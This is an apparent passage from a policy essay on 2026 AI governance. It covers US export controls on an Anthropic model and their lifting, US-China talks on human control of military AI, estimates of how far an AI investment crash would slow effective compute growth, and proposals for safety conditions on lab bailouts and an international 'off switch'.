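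The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocked more harmless requests. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to supply staff and compute for joint research. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

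Governments can evidently make a lab add safeguards within weeks, but it is less clear that this made anyone much safer. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including a Chinese one, could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) also argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The order also didn't forbid training, so Anthropic could keep working on its next model.

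The way officials made the decision is a bad sign for a larger state role. A Commerce Department official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October the government still had not published its framework for early access to models. A government that also owned or funded the labs could withhold even more information, and the officials judging whether a model was safe might work for the people who had paid for it.

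### Talks with China

Agreements between states could reduce the danger of a race by lowering hostility or letting each side check that the other has stopped racing. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials discussed guardrails in September 2026 even as Trump publicly rejected them. The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

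Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Bessent said they agreed not to let AI launch major military operations on its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

The agreement covers how AI is used, so it gives neither government a reason to spend less on training AI models. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition" and that American labs had to keep their lead. The agreement also seems narrower than the limits Anthropic wanted, since a human could approve an operation in which autonomous weapons then chose their targets. Still, two governments that believed they were in a fight for survival would be unlikely to agree on even this much. Trump and Xi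 are due to meet again in mid-December.

### Would a crash buy time?

Governments have not slowed AI down, but someone worried about AI safety might hope that investors will by refusing to fund it. How long this would delay AI depends mainly on whether training methods keep improving.

Suppose training compute has been growing 3.5-fold a year while methods have become six times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 21-fold a year. If spending stops growing, training compute still grows about 1.4-fold a year because chips get cheaper.

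| | Annual growth in effective compute | Time to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| The boom continues | 21× | 2.3 years |
| Spending is flat, methods improve as before | 8.4× | 3.2 years |
| Spending is flat, methods improve half as fast | 3.4× | 5.6 years |
| Spending is flat, methods stop improving | 1.4× | 21 years |

Flat spending alone would delay a thousandfold increase by about a year. A crash would probably also slow research, because labs need compute for experiments and would lose staff. A delay of around three years is therefore plausible, and it could be longer if budgets fell sharply. But AI can increasingly help with research, which might keep methods improving even with fewer people. The sixfold rate is also very uncertain.

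The value of a few extra years depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic's view that this could be anything from very easy to impossible. If it is very easy, researchers don't need the time, and if it takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it might, three years won't be enough. A short delay helps most if the problem is moderately hard and people use the time to work on it.

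A crash in AI investment would also hurt safety research. Much of it happens inside the labs, which could cut work that brings in no revenue. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares, and a crash would leave less for the safety groups that hoped for some of that money. Indebted data-centre firms might sell chips to anyone who would pay. That would make the chips harder to track, and Hendrycks and colleagues consider tracking them essential for keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists.

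A crash could reduce the number of labs, which usually makes the race safer in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. But if governments then rescued the surviving labs as national champions, enmity would rise and most of the delay from the crash would disappear.

Policymakers therefore shouldn't rely on a crash to make AI safe. They could instead decide now what a lab would have to accept in return for a rescue. A lab close to bankruptcy would have little bargaining power, so a rescue would be an unusually good time to require independent testing, published safety rules and permission for each increase in scale. A defence ministry could just as easily use the rescue to remove limits on military use. If nobody had written safety conditions in advance, officials in a hurry to save the industry might leave them out.

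Governments could also pay for safety research separately, so that its budget wouldn't fall when AI share prices do. One per cent of an Apollo-scale programme would be about $2.5 billion a year.

Barnett and Scher want to go further and build what they call an off switch, the technical and legal means to monitor AI development and halt it internationally. They think even people who oppose a halt should want the ability to order one. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project develop some of the same tools, such as chips that help inspectors check that a country is keeping an agreement. If two governments were about to pay for a trillion-dollar run that neither wanted, such tools could let both stop without trusting each other.
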